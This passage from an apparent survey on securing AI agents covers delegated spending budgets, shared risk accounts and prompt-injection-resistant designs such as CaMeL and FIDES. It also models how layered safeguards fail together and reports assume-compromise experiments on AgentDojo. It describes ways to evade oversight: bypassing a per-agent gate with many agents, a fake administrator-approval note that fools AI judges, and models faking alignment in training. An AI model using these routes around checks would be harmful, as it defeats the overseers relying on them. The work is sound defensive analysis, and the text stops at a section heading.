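The ban on prohibited pairs of actions applies across branches, because all branches in a session share one action history. If one sub-agent reads a confidential file, the gateway blocks another sub-agent in that session from sending an external email.

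### Splitting a budget between agents

Copying a permission does not widen it, but copying a budget increases the total that agents can spend. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that two agents can hold the same narrow scope and both spend the last dollar of a shared budget.

The simplest remedy is to divide the remainder, giving each of the three sub-agents 0.2. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that this keeps a tree of any size within the first agent's budget, provided that what each agent uses itself plus the budgets it gives its sub-agents never exceeds its own budget. Under this condition, an agent with no sub-agents stays within its budget. An agent one level up does too, because its sub-agents can use no more than the budgets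 it gave them. The same reasoning applies at each level up to the first agent.

Software can break the condition in small ways. *Concordat* (2026), a system for structuring how agents interact, subtracts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's. An early version accepted negative allowances, so a parent that gave a sub-agent −100 would have gained 100. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that extend themselves, lends a sub-agent part of its parent's budget and refuses any loan larger than the parent's remaining budget. Its proved limit on budgets covers one batch of loans at a time, not the whole life of the tree of agents.

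Agents can also spend more than their allowances, even when the total of those allowances is limited. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) applies the same rule to tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge. The software can count a call's tokens only when the call ends, so it can stop the next call but not the one that goes over. In a test with 50 research tasks, the allowances never added up to more than the total budget, which Ye and Tan report as zero violations. Yet one agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it.

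Lost messages can also cause overspending. Zhu and Wang consider a budget for two payments, divided equally between agents A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply is lost. After waiting, the controlling software treats A as failed and returns A's unit to the common budget. B spends that unit, and then A's original payment goes through. The agents have now made three payments from a budget for two, although every division of the budget added up correctly. Waiting longer does not help, because the controller cannot distinguish a payment that never happened from one whose confirmation is late.

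The solution is to keep an uncertain payment charged against the budget until there is proof of what happened. Each unit of the budget is in exactly one of six states: available, in transit between agents, reserved, uncertain, spent or written off. The six amounts must add up to what the person originally issued. A unit leaves the uncertain state only if there is a signed receipt, if there is proof that the payment did not happen and no longer can, or if the unit is permanently written off. In A's case, the unit would have stayed uncertain and B could not have spent it.

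Zhu and Wang prove that total charges then stay within the budget despite crashes, repeated messages and broken connections. They assume that agents can pay only through the gateway, that the gateway enforces a maximum charge for each action, and that the stored records survive a crash. However, some money may stay locked indefinitely. They also prove that if the network splits in two, an unallocated unit of the budget cannot stay available on both sides, because both might spend it. Dividing the budget beforehand lets both sides continue, but a busy agent then cannot use an idle agent's share.

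### One account for a whole fleet

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, check every action against shared accounts instead of dividing the money among agents. In their example, a company has fifty purchasing agents, each of which may place orders of up to $50,000, and will tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a trading day. If a price alert prompts all fifty to buy at once, their orders could total $2.5 million even though each is within its agent's limit.

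Exposure is measured by residual loss, the harm left after refunds, compensation and other recovery. A draft order that the company can cancel has almost no residual loss, whereas a signed long-term contract may cost nearly its full value. The residual loss isn't known in advance, so the runtime charges each action e c_γ(e), the γ-quantile of its estimated loss distribution. With γ = 0.95, the loss should be no more than the charge 95% of the time. In the purchasing example, the average loss is 25% of an order's value and the 95% charge is 52%. A $40,000 order therefore has an expected loss of $10,000 and a charge of $20,800.

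An action counts against three accounts: the agent's, that of the workflow it belongs to, and the tenant's, meaning the organisation that owns the agents. Before the action takes place, the runtime goes through a reserve step:

1. A trusted pricing service sets the charge. The agent has no say in it.
2. For each of the three accounts, the runtime adds the charge to the amounts already reserved and committed. If the sum exceeds any account's budget, it denies the action.
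3. If all three have room, it reserves the charge in all of them.

The runtime performs the last two steps as one indivisible operation, so two agents cannot both claim the same remaining amount. It later confirms the reservation if the action goes ahead and cancels it if not. With a $250,000 budget, the tenant's account has room for twelve $40,000 orders, whose charges total $249,600. The runtime denies the thirteenth, whichever agent places it. In their simulation of such a fleet, losses exceeded the company's tolerance in every run when the agents had separate limits, and in no run when they shared an account and the charges were correct.

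This also solves the problem of the three sub-agents. Each may have 0.6 left in its own account, but the workflow's account has only 0.6 for all of them. Unlike fixed shares, a shared account lets a busy agent use what an idle one doesn't need. It also lets a compromised agent use up the whole amount and stop the others from working. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest smaller limits for each workflow to contain this, which brings back some of the waste of fixed shares.

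### Declared charges and real losses

The reserve step guarantees that the declared charges never add up to more than the budget. This guarantee holds only if identities are reliable, each account has one consistent record, no reservation can be confirmed twice, and charges come from a trusted source. The budget also refills after a set period, so a limit of $250,000 a day allows $1.25 million over five days, plus any exceptions a supervisor approves.

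Mohammadi and Bindschaedler state that the account limits real losses only if the prices are right. Prices can be wrong when losses share a cause. If the twelve orders go to suppliers that all run into trouble together, the company might lose 75% of each order's value instead of 25%. Its real loss would be $360,000, although the account shows $249,600 and no overdraft. The runtime also undercharges for every final transfer if the payment tool's specification wrongly describes those transfers as refundable.

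Charging each action a quantile of its possible loss can leave large risks uncounted, even when the estimates are exact and the losses are independent. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing $10,000 and otherwise loses nothing. Its 95% charge is zero because it loses nothing at least 95% of the time. The runtime would admit a thousand such actions without using any of the budget, and the expected loss would be $400,000. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler note that a quantile can understate combined risk and mention expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, as an alternative. In this example, it is $8,000 for each action. Expected shortfall seems the better choice where agents take many actions that are usually harmless and occasionally very costly.

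Muruaga's hand-set weights have the same limitation. Zhu and Wang partly avoid it by requiring the gateway to enforce a maximum charge. A gateway can cap the price of a purchase or the number of messages sent, but not the consequences of a leaked medical record.

### What coordinated agents can do before a denial

Some systems limit repeated actions without estimating the loss from each one. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a gate that scores each request's risk from the action, the resource and the agent's recent history. The gate approves requests that score up to 39, sends those that score 40 to 69 for human review, and denies those that score 70 or more.

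Fernandez tested several coordinating agents, each repeating the same money-transfer request with a starting score of 35. The gate approved each agent's first two requests. It sent the third for review because repetition had raised the score to 50, and denied the fourth, which scored 70. Since the gate keeps a separate history for each agent, N agents got 2N approvals. Fernandez measured this with one, two, three and five agents, and the formula follows from the scoring rules.

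2N is better understood as the total number of operations approved across all N agents. Fernandez describes it as the number approved before the first denial, which is accurate only if the agents take turns, in which case the first denial comes at request 3N + 1. If each agent instead makes all its requests before the next one starts, the first denial comes at the fourth request, after only two approvals, and the other agents still get two approvals each.

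The 2N total also covers only one burst of identical requests. The rule that stops the third approval counts repetitions within five minutes, so an agent that keeps making two transfers and then waiting five minutes would get up to 24 approvals an hour. The rule also counts each resource separately, so an agent that spread its requests over ten accounts could get two approvals for each. And 2N counts operations, not losses, so two transfers could empty an account.

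Above all, the bound grows with N, the number of agents, and the protocol does not limit N, so an attacker who can create a hundred agents gets 200 approvals. Fernandez presents the linear growth as a protection, because coordination gives each agent no more than it would have alone, and leaves limits across agents to other parts of the system.

A spending limit may not cap the number of agents, because some agents are free. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that is limited to one worker but signs up for four free ones under four names. They propose counting everything under the same controller together, so that a new name or a new grant of authority does not restart the count. A rule such as "at most one active worker" then holds however the agent obtains its workers. If N is limited this way, 2N is a fixed number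 for each burst.

Their paper also describes a gap in any limit set at the start of a task. An agent with permission to spend $20 on a small cloud server may receive one with administrator credentials. The purchase is within budget, but the agent now has far more authority. They therefore quarantine anything an agent acquires until software has checked what the new resource can do. Without this step, the agent's blast radius could grow during the session even though it never grows along the delegation chain.

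### Limiting what a deceived model can change

Prohibited pairs block harmless actions too, since an agent that reads one confidential file can no longer send any external email. Information-flow designs instead track where each piece of data came from and where it may go. Muruaga describes prohibited combinations as a coarse version of the same idea, one that records types of action rather than the data itself.

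*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that separates the choice of actions from the data they use. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted material such as emails and web pages. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records every value's sources and who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy.

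Suppose a user asks for the quarterly report to go to the address in the meeting notes. The program has three steps: open the notes, extract the address and send the report there. An attacker has added a line to the notes with instructions to send the payroll file to a different address and then delete the notes. Even if the second model is completely deceived, it can only return the wrong address. It cannot replace the report with the payroll file or add a deletion, because the program was complete before any model read the notes. The policy can refuse to send the report to an address that came from an untrusted source, unless the recipient already has permission to read it.

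When the second model is deceived, the damage envelope contains only the sequences of actions that the existing program can produce with different values. Its size depends on the program. If the program pays every invoice in a folder, a deceived model can change the amounts and the payees, and the policy or a spending cap has to catch those changes. If the program deletes a meeting when an email says the meeting is off, a false email can still cause the deletion. A request such as "do whatever is on this list" is hard to turn into a fixed program because the user wants the list to determine the actions.

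*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that lets the model choose each action after seeing earlier results, which suits tasks that can't be planned in advance. FIDES labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES can store it in a variable, which the model can pass to other tools without reading the text. If the model reads the text, FIDES labels its whole context untrusted, and the policy can then block consequential actions such as payments.

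If the planner still needs to know something about the hidden text, it can ask a separate model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. An attacker who deceives that model can change the answer but cannot pass an instruction to the planner. The possible damage is limited to what the planner might do after a wrong answer. If the question is "Is this invoice overdue?", a wrong answer could lead the planner to pay early, but not to pay an account that the attacker named in the invoice.

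Both designs rely on correct labels and policies and on the software that enforces them. If these work correctly, the designs restrict harm even when an attacker fully controls what the reading model returns, which an injection filter cannot do. They do not restrict the total harm from repeated actions, so the system still needs a cumulative budget to stop an attacker who repeats a permitted change.

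## Probability models of layered defences

Proofs about damage envelopes and budgets describe the worst an adversary can do after certain safeguards fail, but not how often those failures happen. Probability models take a failure rate for each safeguard, or layer, and combine these rates into a joint miss rate, the share of harmful actions that every layer fails to stop. The joint miss rate can depend more on how the layers' failures are related than on how good each layer is.

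### Combining miss rates

The simplest method is to multiply the layers' miss rates. If layer i misses a share pᵢ of attacks and the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all n layers is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Independence means that an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. For example, if an injection filter misses 10% of attacks, a permission gateway fails 1% of the time and a spending cap fails 0.1% of the time, all independently, then one attack in a million gets past all three. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give this rule for AI safeguards and warn that it needs correcting when layers don't fail independently.

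Assuming that safeguards fail independently can greatly understate the chance that they all fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together in one case in ten billion. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so using ten techniques gives no more protection than using one.

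Some limits hold however the failures are related:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ the smallest pᵢ.

The upper limit holds because an attack that gets past every layer must get past the best one. Two filters that each miss 60% of attacks illustrate the lower limit. Each stops 40%, so together they stop at most 80%, and at least 20% get through. For the filter, gateway and cap, the limits are zero and 0.1%. The estimate of one in a million could therefore be too low by a factor of a thousand, and testing each layer separately would not reveal this.

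Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) applies limits of this kind to both the misses and the false alarms of a gate that blocks an action if any of several AI judges flags it. If two judges each miss 10% of harmful actions and wrongly flag 20% of harmless ones, the gate misses between 0% and 10% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks between 20% and 40% of harmless ones. Adding the second judge therefore may not catch any more harmful actions, and it can't reduce false alarms.

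Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the correct overall miss rate if each layer is tested on attacks that all the earlier layers missed. But the number of such attacks shrinks quickly. If a tester starts with 1,000 attacks and the filter misses 10%, only 100 are left for testing the gateway. If the gateway then misses 1% of those, only one is left for testing the cap.

### One cause, several failures

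Engineers who build backup systems often allow for shared causes with a number called the beta factor, β. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, defines it as the probability that, when one component fails, a common cause has made others fail too. For two identical layers with miss rate p, a simple version of the model is:

joint miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The βp term covers common causes, and the squared term covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 1% and β = 10%, the joint miss rate is about 0.108%, roughly eleven times the 0.01% that the product rule gives. A third identical layer almost eliminates the coincidences, but neither it nor any further identical layer reduces the 0.1% from common causes.

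Littlewood cites estimates of β between 0.07 and 0.4 for hardware. In one example, a system works as long as two of its three components do, and it must fail less than once in a thousand uses. If failures were independent, each component could fail up to 1.8% of the time, but a realistic allowance for common causes lowers that limit to 0.5%. There is no particular reason to expect the same range of β for an agent's safeguards.

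Littlewood also doubts that β stays constant as components improve. Extra testing might remove shared faults as quickly as separate ones, or it might remove mostly the separate ones. In the example with p = 1% and β = 10%, shared faults cause misses 0.1% of the time. If developers cut p to 0.1% without fixing any shared fault, β rises to 100% and the joint miss rate stays at about 0.1%.

A stolen signing key can be a common cause of failure in an agent system, because forged tokens would pass several of SentinelAgent's checks at once. A shared model can be another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write, defend and test, argues that if a model tends not to avoid a flaw when writing software, it also tends to miss that flaw when checking it.

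### Hard cases

Layers can fail together even when they have no fault in common. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modelled several programs that different teams write separately for the same job. If some inputs are harder than others, the programs will tend to fail on the same inputs. The argument carries over to security layers. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen layer misses attack x. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, derive the result in steps that amount to these:

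1. On any particular attack x, two separately built layers fail independently, so both miss it with probability θ(x)².
2. Over all attacks, the joint miss rate is the average of θ(x)².
3. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so the joint miss rate is (mean of θ)² + Var(θ).

The product rule gives only the squared mean and omits the variance. Since a variance is never negative, the rule never overestimates the risk in this model, and it is exact only if every attack is equally hard.

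Suppose 90% of attacks are easy, and each layer misses 2% of those. The other 10% are hard, and each layer misses 82% of them. Each layer's overall miss rate is then 10%, so the product rule gives 1% for two layers. The true figure is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82², or 6.8%. A third similar layer lowers it only to 5.5%, while the product rule gives 0.1%. Difficulty seems to matter in practice too. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examines a set of defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and attributes most of the association between the defences to difficulty.

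The model assumes that attacks arrive at random in fixed proportions. But an attacker who discovers which attacks are hard to catch will send only those, and two layers will then miss 67% of them.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams build by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and a covariance replaces the variance:

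joint miss rate = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

If the attacks that are hard for one layer to catch are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two layers together miss fewer attacks than the product rule predicts. Suppose half of all attacks use disguised wording to request a forbidden tool, and half use crude wording to misuse a permitted tool. A filter misses 18% of the disguised attacks and 2% of the crude ones, while a gateway misses 2% of the disguised attacks and 18% of the crude ones. Each layer misses 10% of attacks overall, but together they miss only 0.36%, and the attacker gains nothing by switching from one kind of attack to the other.

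The attacker can still combine the two by using disguised wording to misuse a permitted tool. Each layer misses 18% of such attacks, so the pair misses 3.24%, nine times as many as before. Layers that use different methods therefore help against an intelligent attacker, but a test that leaves out combined attacks will overstate the benefit.

### From miss rates to expected loss

A joint miss rate counts only the attacks that defeat every layer, and partial failures can also be costly. To include them, a designer can combine the probabilities with the damage envelope D(E), the harmful actions still open after an adversary evades the set of layers E:

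total exposure = Σ P(E) × L(E), taken over every set E.

P(E) is the probability that an attack evades exactly the layers in E, and L(E) is the largest loss that the actions in D(E) allow. Because L(E) is a maximum, the total is an upper limit on the average loss per attack if the probabilities are right.

Suppose the same filter, gateway and cap are in place, and the filter prevents all loss when it works. If the filter fails but the gateway holds, the attacker can take $500. If both fail, the cap limits the loss to $5,000, but if the cap fails too, the loss is $1,000,000. The eight possible combinations of failures lead to only four outcomes. In the last column of the table, failures overlap as much as possible, so the cap fails only when the gateway does, and the gateway fails only when the filter does.

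| Outcome | Loss | Probability if independent | Probability if failures coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter stops the attack | $0 | 90% | 90% |
| Filter fails, gateway holds | $500 | 9.9% | 9% |
| Filter and gateway fail, cap holds | $5,000 | 0.0999% | 0.9% |
| All three fail | $1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| **Expected loss per attack** | | **about $55** | **$1,090** |

Each layer's failure rate is the same in both columns. Without any assumption about how failures are related, the expected loss lies between $50 and $1,090. It is $50 if the gateway always holds when the filter fails.

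Whether failures are independent also affects which layer is worth improving. If they are independent, halving the filter's miss rate saves about $28 per attack, while halving the cap's failure rate saves 50 cents. If they coincide, the filter improvement saves $25 and the cap improvement saves almost $500. A company that assumed independence would probably spend its money on the filter.

Even occasional shared failures can greatly increase the expected loss. Suppose the layers are otherwise independent, but in one attack in 10,000 the attacker has an administrator's password that switches off all three. That adds about $100 to the expected loss, nearly tripling it. A test with a few hundred attacks would probably include no such case.

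### Repeated attempts

Attackers can try again. If each attempt gets past every layer with probability q and the attempts are independent, at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. For a thousand attempts, that probability is 0.1% if q is one in a million and 63% if q is one in a thousand.

Correlation between attack attempts helps the defender, although correlation between layers usually hurts. If an attacker makes a hundred independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If the attempts are identical and all succeed or fail together, the chance is still only 1%. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, observes that today's worms and botnets make nearly identical attempts. AI could make each attempt different, and Lohn models the consequences.

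With n independent layers that each fail with probability p, the chance of at least one breach in N attacks is 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ. Ten layers that each fail 43% of the time keep that chance at about 0.1% for five attacks. Since pⁿ shrinks exponentially as n grows, Lohn concludes that a small increase in the number of layers can offset an exponential increase in the number of attacks. By this formula, keeping the same chance of a breach for five million attacks would require only 27 layers, but the designer would have to find 17 more safeguards that fail independently of the first ten and of one another. If one attack in a million exploits a weakness that all the layers share, five million independent attacks will almost certainly include a successful one, however many layers there are.

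Layers can also help by slowing an attacker until someone notices. If detection happens at a constant rate λ and each layer takes time τ to break, an attacker gets through n layers unnoticed with probability e^(−λτn). When the average time to detection equals the time to break one layer, an attacker gets through five layers unnoticed 0.7% of the time. But if the attacker needs one second per layer and detection takes ten minutes on average, the figure is 99%. Lohn points out that defenders can add delays deliberately, for example by requiring human approval or limiting transfer speeds.

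Lohn's last model concerns attackers who learn. A broken layer stays broken until the defender detects the attacker and repairs everything. The main example has 15 layers. Each layer takes 20 attempts on average to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected. Lohn calculates that 100,000 separate campaigns together have less than a 5% chance of producing even one breach.

This figure is much too low, because the calculation assumes that every campaign makes the average number of failed attempts, 285. An attacker has about a one in two million chance of staying hidden through that many failures. But the number of attempts varies in Lohn's model, and some campaigns need far fewer. At each layer, an attempt has a 5% chance of breaking through and about the same chance of leading to detection, so the attacker gets past the layer unnoticed about half the time. The chance of getting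 past all 15 layers unnoticed is about one in 22,000. Among 100,000 campaigns, four or five would succeed on average, and the chance of at least one breach is about 99%.

Lohn's general conclusion about adding layers still holds after the correction. It takes 22 layers to bring the chance below 5%, and with 30 it falls to about 0.02%. These figures depend on the assumption that the layers fail independently.

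### An error budget for many steps

A single task may give an agent's safeguards many chances to fail. Ray distinguishes rules that exact software can check, such as a daily limit on transfers, from rules such as "never email personal data to an unapproved address". A person or an AI must judge whether an email contains personal data, and an AI judge will make mistakes. Suppose a share q of the agent's proposed steps are harmful, the judge misses a share m of those, and the steps are independent. A task of H steps then includes at least one harmful action with probability 1 − (1 − qm)ᴴ. With q = 5%, m = 10% and H = 50, this probability is 22%.

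Ray keeps the risk for a whole task of H steps below δ by limiting the chance of error at each step to δ/H. For a 5% limit over 50 steps, the judge may miss a harmful action at most 0.1% of the time. This works even if the steps are not independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances.

Ray uses conformal risk control to set how suspicious the judge must be before it blocks an action. The method sets this threshold using known harmful examples and guarantees a limit on the average miss rate, provided that future harmful actions are statistically like the examples. It adds one miss to the count as a precaution, so n examples can never certify a rate below 1/(n + 1). Certifying 0.1% therefore takes at least 999 harmful examples, even for a judge that makes no mistakes. Ray notes that calibrating on complete tasks avoids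 dividing the budget by H, but this requires a collection of such tasks.

The method performed poorly in Ray's test, in which 23 AI judges scored 132 instructions, 35 of them harmful. Ray repeatedly split the instructions in two, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. With a 5% limit on missed harmful instructions, every judge blocked everything. The small sample is enough to explain this, since 17 or 18 harmful examples are too few to certify that limit for any judge. With a 10% limit, a judge using the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of harmful instructions but blocked 78% of harmless ones.

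An attacker can also change the text that the judge reads. Let η be the largest increase in the miss rate that an attacker can cause with a limited change, such as 16 extra tokens. If Ray's gate is calibrated without attacks and then faces this attacker, the risk for the whole task is at most:

min{1, δ + Hη}.

With δ = 5%, 50 steps and η = 1%, the limit is 55%. With η = 2% it reaches 100% and provides no guarantee. Ray added a 16-token note claiming an administrator's approval, which raised the miss rate of eight of the eleven judges tested by between 20 and 60 percentage points. For those judges, the limit provides no guarantee on tasks of five or more steps, although an attack may still fail. The designer can restore the guarantee by reducing the error budget per step to δ/H − η, but only if η is below δ/H, which is 0.1% in the 50-step example. This also requires a proof that no permitted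 change could raise the miss rate by more than η, which testing a few attacks cannot provide.

The formula with independent steps also ignores that blocking an action can change what the agent does next. Two agents might behave identically without a gate, but after a block one might stop while the other tries a different harmful action. Ray ran an agent through 949 tasks with and without a gate. A strict gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls and cut the share of tasks completed from 25% to 18%. In a separate comparison of 389 paired runs, the same gate prevented 34 attacks, but 5 others succeeded only when the gate was present. A more lenient gate prevented 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only when it was present. Ray concludes that designers cannot predict a gate's effect from its miss rate and the agent's behaviour without the gate.

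### Whether alignment techniques share failure modes

All these models need information about which layers fail under the same conditions. Dung and Mai try to provide it for alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make an AI model's own behaviour safe. They use argument and published research to assess each of seven techniques against each of seven conditions that might cause failure.

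Three of the techniques are cheap to add to current training methods:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another model's ratings.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model.

Dung and Mai find that all three techniques are vulnerable to the same five conditions. AI capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. A model may learn early in training to fake good behaviour. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may make it misbehave in many other areas. Judging an answer may be about as hard as producing one. Good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations. Using the three techniques together would therefore give much less protection than the product rule suggests.

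Dung and Mai are more hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a model that is faking. In representation engineering, developers find and adjust the internal activity that goes with a concept such as honesty. A model that learns early to deceive could defeat representation engineering, but unlike debate, the method does not depend on human judges or on models refusing to collude. The only condition that clearly threatens both methods is behaviour that fails to carry over from training. Dung and Mai knew of no state-of-the-art general model trained with debate, so whether the combination works is an open question.

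The assessments are tentative, and one is inconsistent. In iterated amplification, a person repeatedly splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems and trains a stronger system on the results. Dung and Mai rate this technique as safe from deception and collusion in their table but describe it as prone to both in their text.

Each shared failure condition corresponds to a hard attack in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Calculating a correlation or a joint failure rate from these conditions would require knowing how likely each condition is and how often each technique fails under it, and Dung and Mai estimate neither. Their analysis also leaves out monitoring and other controls on a running system, so it applies to an agent's safeguards mainly where one of them is itself a model. An agent and a judge both trained with RLHF could fail under the same five conditions, whereas a spending cap in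 ordinary software would fail for other reasons.

In the best reply, a reader of *Plans to build AGI with nuclear reactor-like safety lack…*, a LessWrong article about the research, objected that nuclear engineering is the wrong model because a reactor is not an intelligent adversary. Such an adversary can make normally separate failures happen together, so the reader thought it doesn't matter whether failures are correlated. The article's author accepted the criticism.

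A correlation measured on ordinary failures is little guide to how layers will fail under deliberate attack. An adversary can make two layers fail together only if some available attack defeats both, and whether such an attack exists depends on how the layers work. Geer argues in *A Rubicon* that, against intelligent opponents, extra copies of a defence only repeat its vulnerabilities, so defenders need mechanisms that do not fail in the same ways.

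*The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) concedes that a powerful misaligned AI might be able to break every defence at once, but argues that in practice the AI will not know exactly which defences are in place. This seems a good reason to expect some benefit from layers on the first attempt. It is less convincing when the adversary can try repeatedly, because each failed attempt may reveal something about the defence that stopped it.

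### A risk score and its inputs

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, propose a method for scoring the risk that remains after an organisation applies its controls. The user first describes a path along which a failure spreads, for example from a corrupted document to a model's decision and then to a customer's account. The score for that path is:

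risk = (F × R × E × S × A) / K.

F is how often the threat occurs, R how reachable the path is, E how easy it is to exploit, S how severe the final consequence is, and A how much the harm grows on the way. K measures how well the controls work: it is the probability of reaching catastrophe within a set time without the controls, divided by the probability with them. Karim and colleagues calculate K from a Markov model, in which the system moves at random between conditions such as safe, compromised, detected, contained, recovered and catastrophic.

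The method's examples are a warehouse robot that might cause a collision and a bank's agent that processes loan documents. For the robot, K is 1.527 and the probability of catastrophe with controls is 50.6%, which implies 77% without them. For the bank's agent, K is 1.339, and the controls reduce the probability from about 30% to 22%. Both calculations cover only 0.75 seconds, which suits a robot that has to stop in time but is very short for a loan process whose failure path includes a delayed review.

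The researchers also weaken the controls one at a time, which is close to testing the failure of a single safeguard. The robot's score rises most when response or detection is weak, and the bank agent's when detection is weak. But the method gives each path a single severity and a single K, so unlike the exposure formula, it does not show how the possible loss changes with each combination of failed layers. Karim and colleagues also suggest approximating K by multiplying the effects of separate controls. This is the product rule and has the same weakness, and they warn that users must model overlapping controls together.

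The final scores are about 2.56 million for the robot and 0.97 million for the bank's agent. Karim and colleagues say that these scores, which are not in dollars, are useful only for comparison. Even the comparison depends mostly on the values the researchers assumed for severity and amplification. Those values alone would make the robot's score 2.64 times the agent's, and the actual ratio is 2.65 because the other inputs almost cancel out.

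Karim and colleagues acknowledge that experts assigned the input values, and they leave measuring these values in deployed systems to future work. They also treat the five terms in the numerator as independent, although a path that is easy to reach may well be easy to exploit and attract more attacks. In their 5,000 simulations with varying inputs, the robot's average score was 2.55 million, and 5% of runs scored above 6.77 million. This spread depends on the input ranges they chose, so it cannot be used to detect errors in those ranges.

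## Experiments that start from a compromised agent or a failed safeguard

Probability models require estimates of how often safeguards fail. An experimenter can avoid estimating one of these rates by assuming that an attacker has already evaded one defense. The experimenter makes the agent obey the attacker, or switches off a safeguard, and measures how much harm the remaining safeguards fail to prevent. This test doesn't measure how often attackers would evade the first defense.

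### Taking the model's good behaviour out of the test

*Parallax* (2026), a paper about a system that separates an agent's reasoning from the software that carries out its actions, calls this method "Assume-Compromise Evaluation". A test program sends harmful tool calls to the safeguards without involving a model. An earlier attempt to run the attacks through real models was uninformative because Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused all of them whether or not the safeguards were on. A weaker model, Qwen 2.5 3B, agreed to delete files in a brief trial, so designers can't count on refusal.

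*APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make payments, gets a similar effect with a prompt. In one of the benchmark's levels, the agent has no permission to pay anyone, but the prompt tells the model to call the transfer tool anyway and says that a guard will intercept the call.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, let models make real mistakes and then replayed them. Five small models worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. After a model read text that contained a malicious instruction, it chose one request, and Hagverdiyev submitted that same request under four kinds of credentials. If the model had chosen again each time, it might have requested a deletion under one kind and a harmless read under another, so any difference in the results would have been partly luck.

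The models chose 2,054 requests outside their task's authority. Broad credentials allowed 1,649 of these, while three kinds of credentials limited to the task's own actions and resources allowed none. The other 405 failed even with broad credentials, so their failure can't be attributed to the narrower limits.

When no attack succeeds in such a test, the result mostly confirms that the software follows its rules. Hagverdiyev expected this result from any correctly enforced permission, and *APort Vault* attributes its own to a correctly configured policy engine. Successful attacks are more informative. In one of Hagverdiyev's earlier trials, an agent with narrow credentials made the same legitimate payment twice, which the credentials allowed.

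### Inserting the attacker's call in 609 tasks

Muruaga tested the *Bounded Agents* system on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that pairs ordinary tasks with injected attacks and lists the tool calls that would carry out each attack. After the agent's first legitimate call, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call as if the model had chosen it. The benchmark had a call to insert for 609 task-attack pairs, and Muruaga ran each pair once with the defence and once without it.

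| Domain | Attack | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Send data out by email | 90.0% | 0% |
| Office work | Delete files or emails | 48.8% | 5.0% |
| Office work | Create calendar events | 97.5% | 30.0% |
| Banking | Send money to the attacker | 75.0% | 0% |
| Banking | Change a scheduled payment | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Banking | Change the password | 87.5% | 0% |
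| Travel | Send data out by email | 90.0% | 0% |
| Travel | Make bookings or calendar entries | 86.7% | 0% |
| Workplace chat | Post data to a web page | 100% | 0% |
| Workplace chat | Send data in a direct message | 100% | 0% |
| Workplace chat | Fetch the attacker's web page | 100% | 0% |
| Workplace chat | Remove a user | 0% | 0% |

Some attacks fail even without a defence because AgentDojo scores attacks by their final result. For example, an inserted email achieves nothing if the agent has not yet read the data the attacker wants.

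Exfiltration, the theft of data or money, fell to zero in all four domains, from between 75% and 100%. Most of this drop came from the ban on certain combinations of actions. To counter destruction and manipulation, Muruaga relied mainly on a statement of intent, which lists the actions and resources that the task needs. The person starting the session declares it in advance, and the gateway refuses anything not on the list.

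The overall success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destruction and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation. Excluding attempts to remove a chat user, which never worked, the destruction rate fell from 48.8% to 5.0%. The 12.1% for manipulation combines a 30% success rate for calendar attacks in office work with zero in travel.

### The attacks that succeeded

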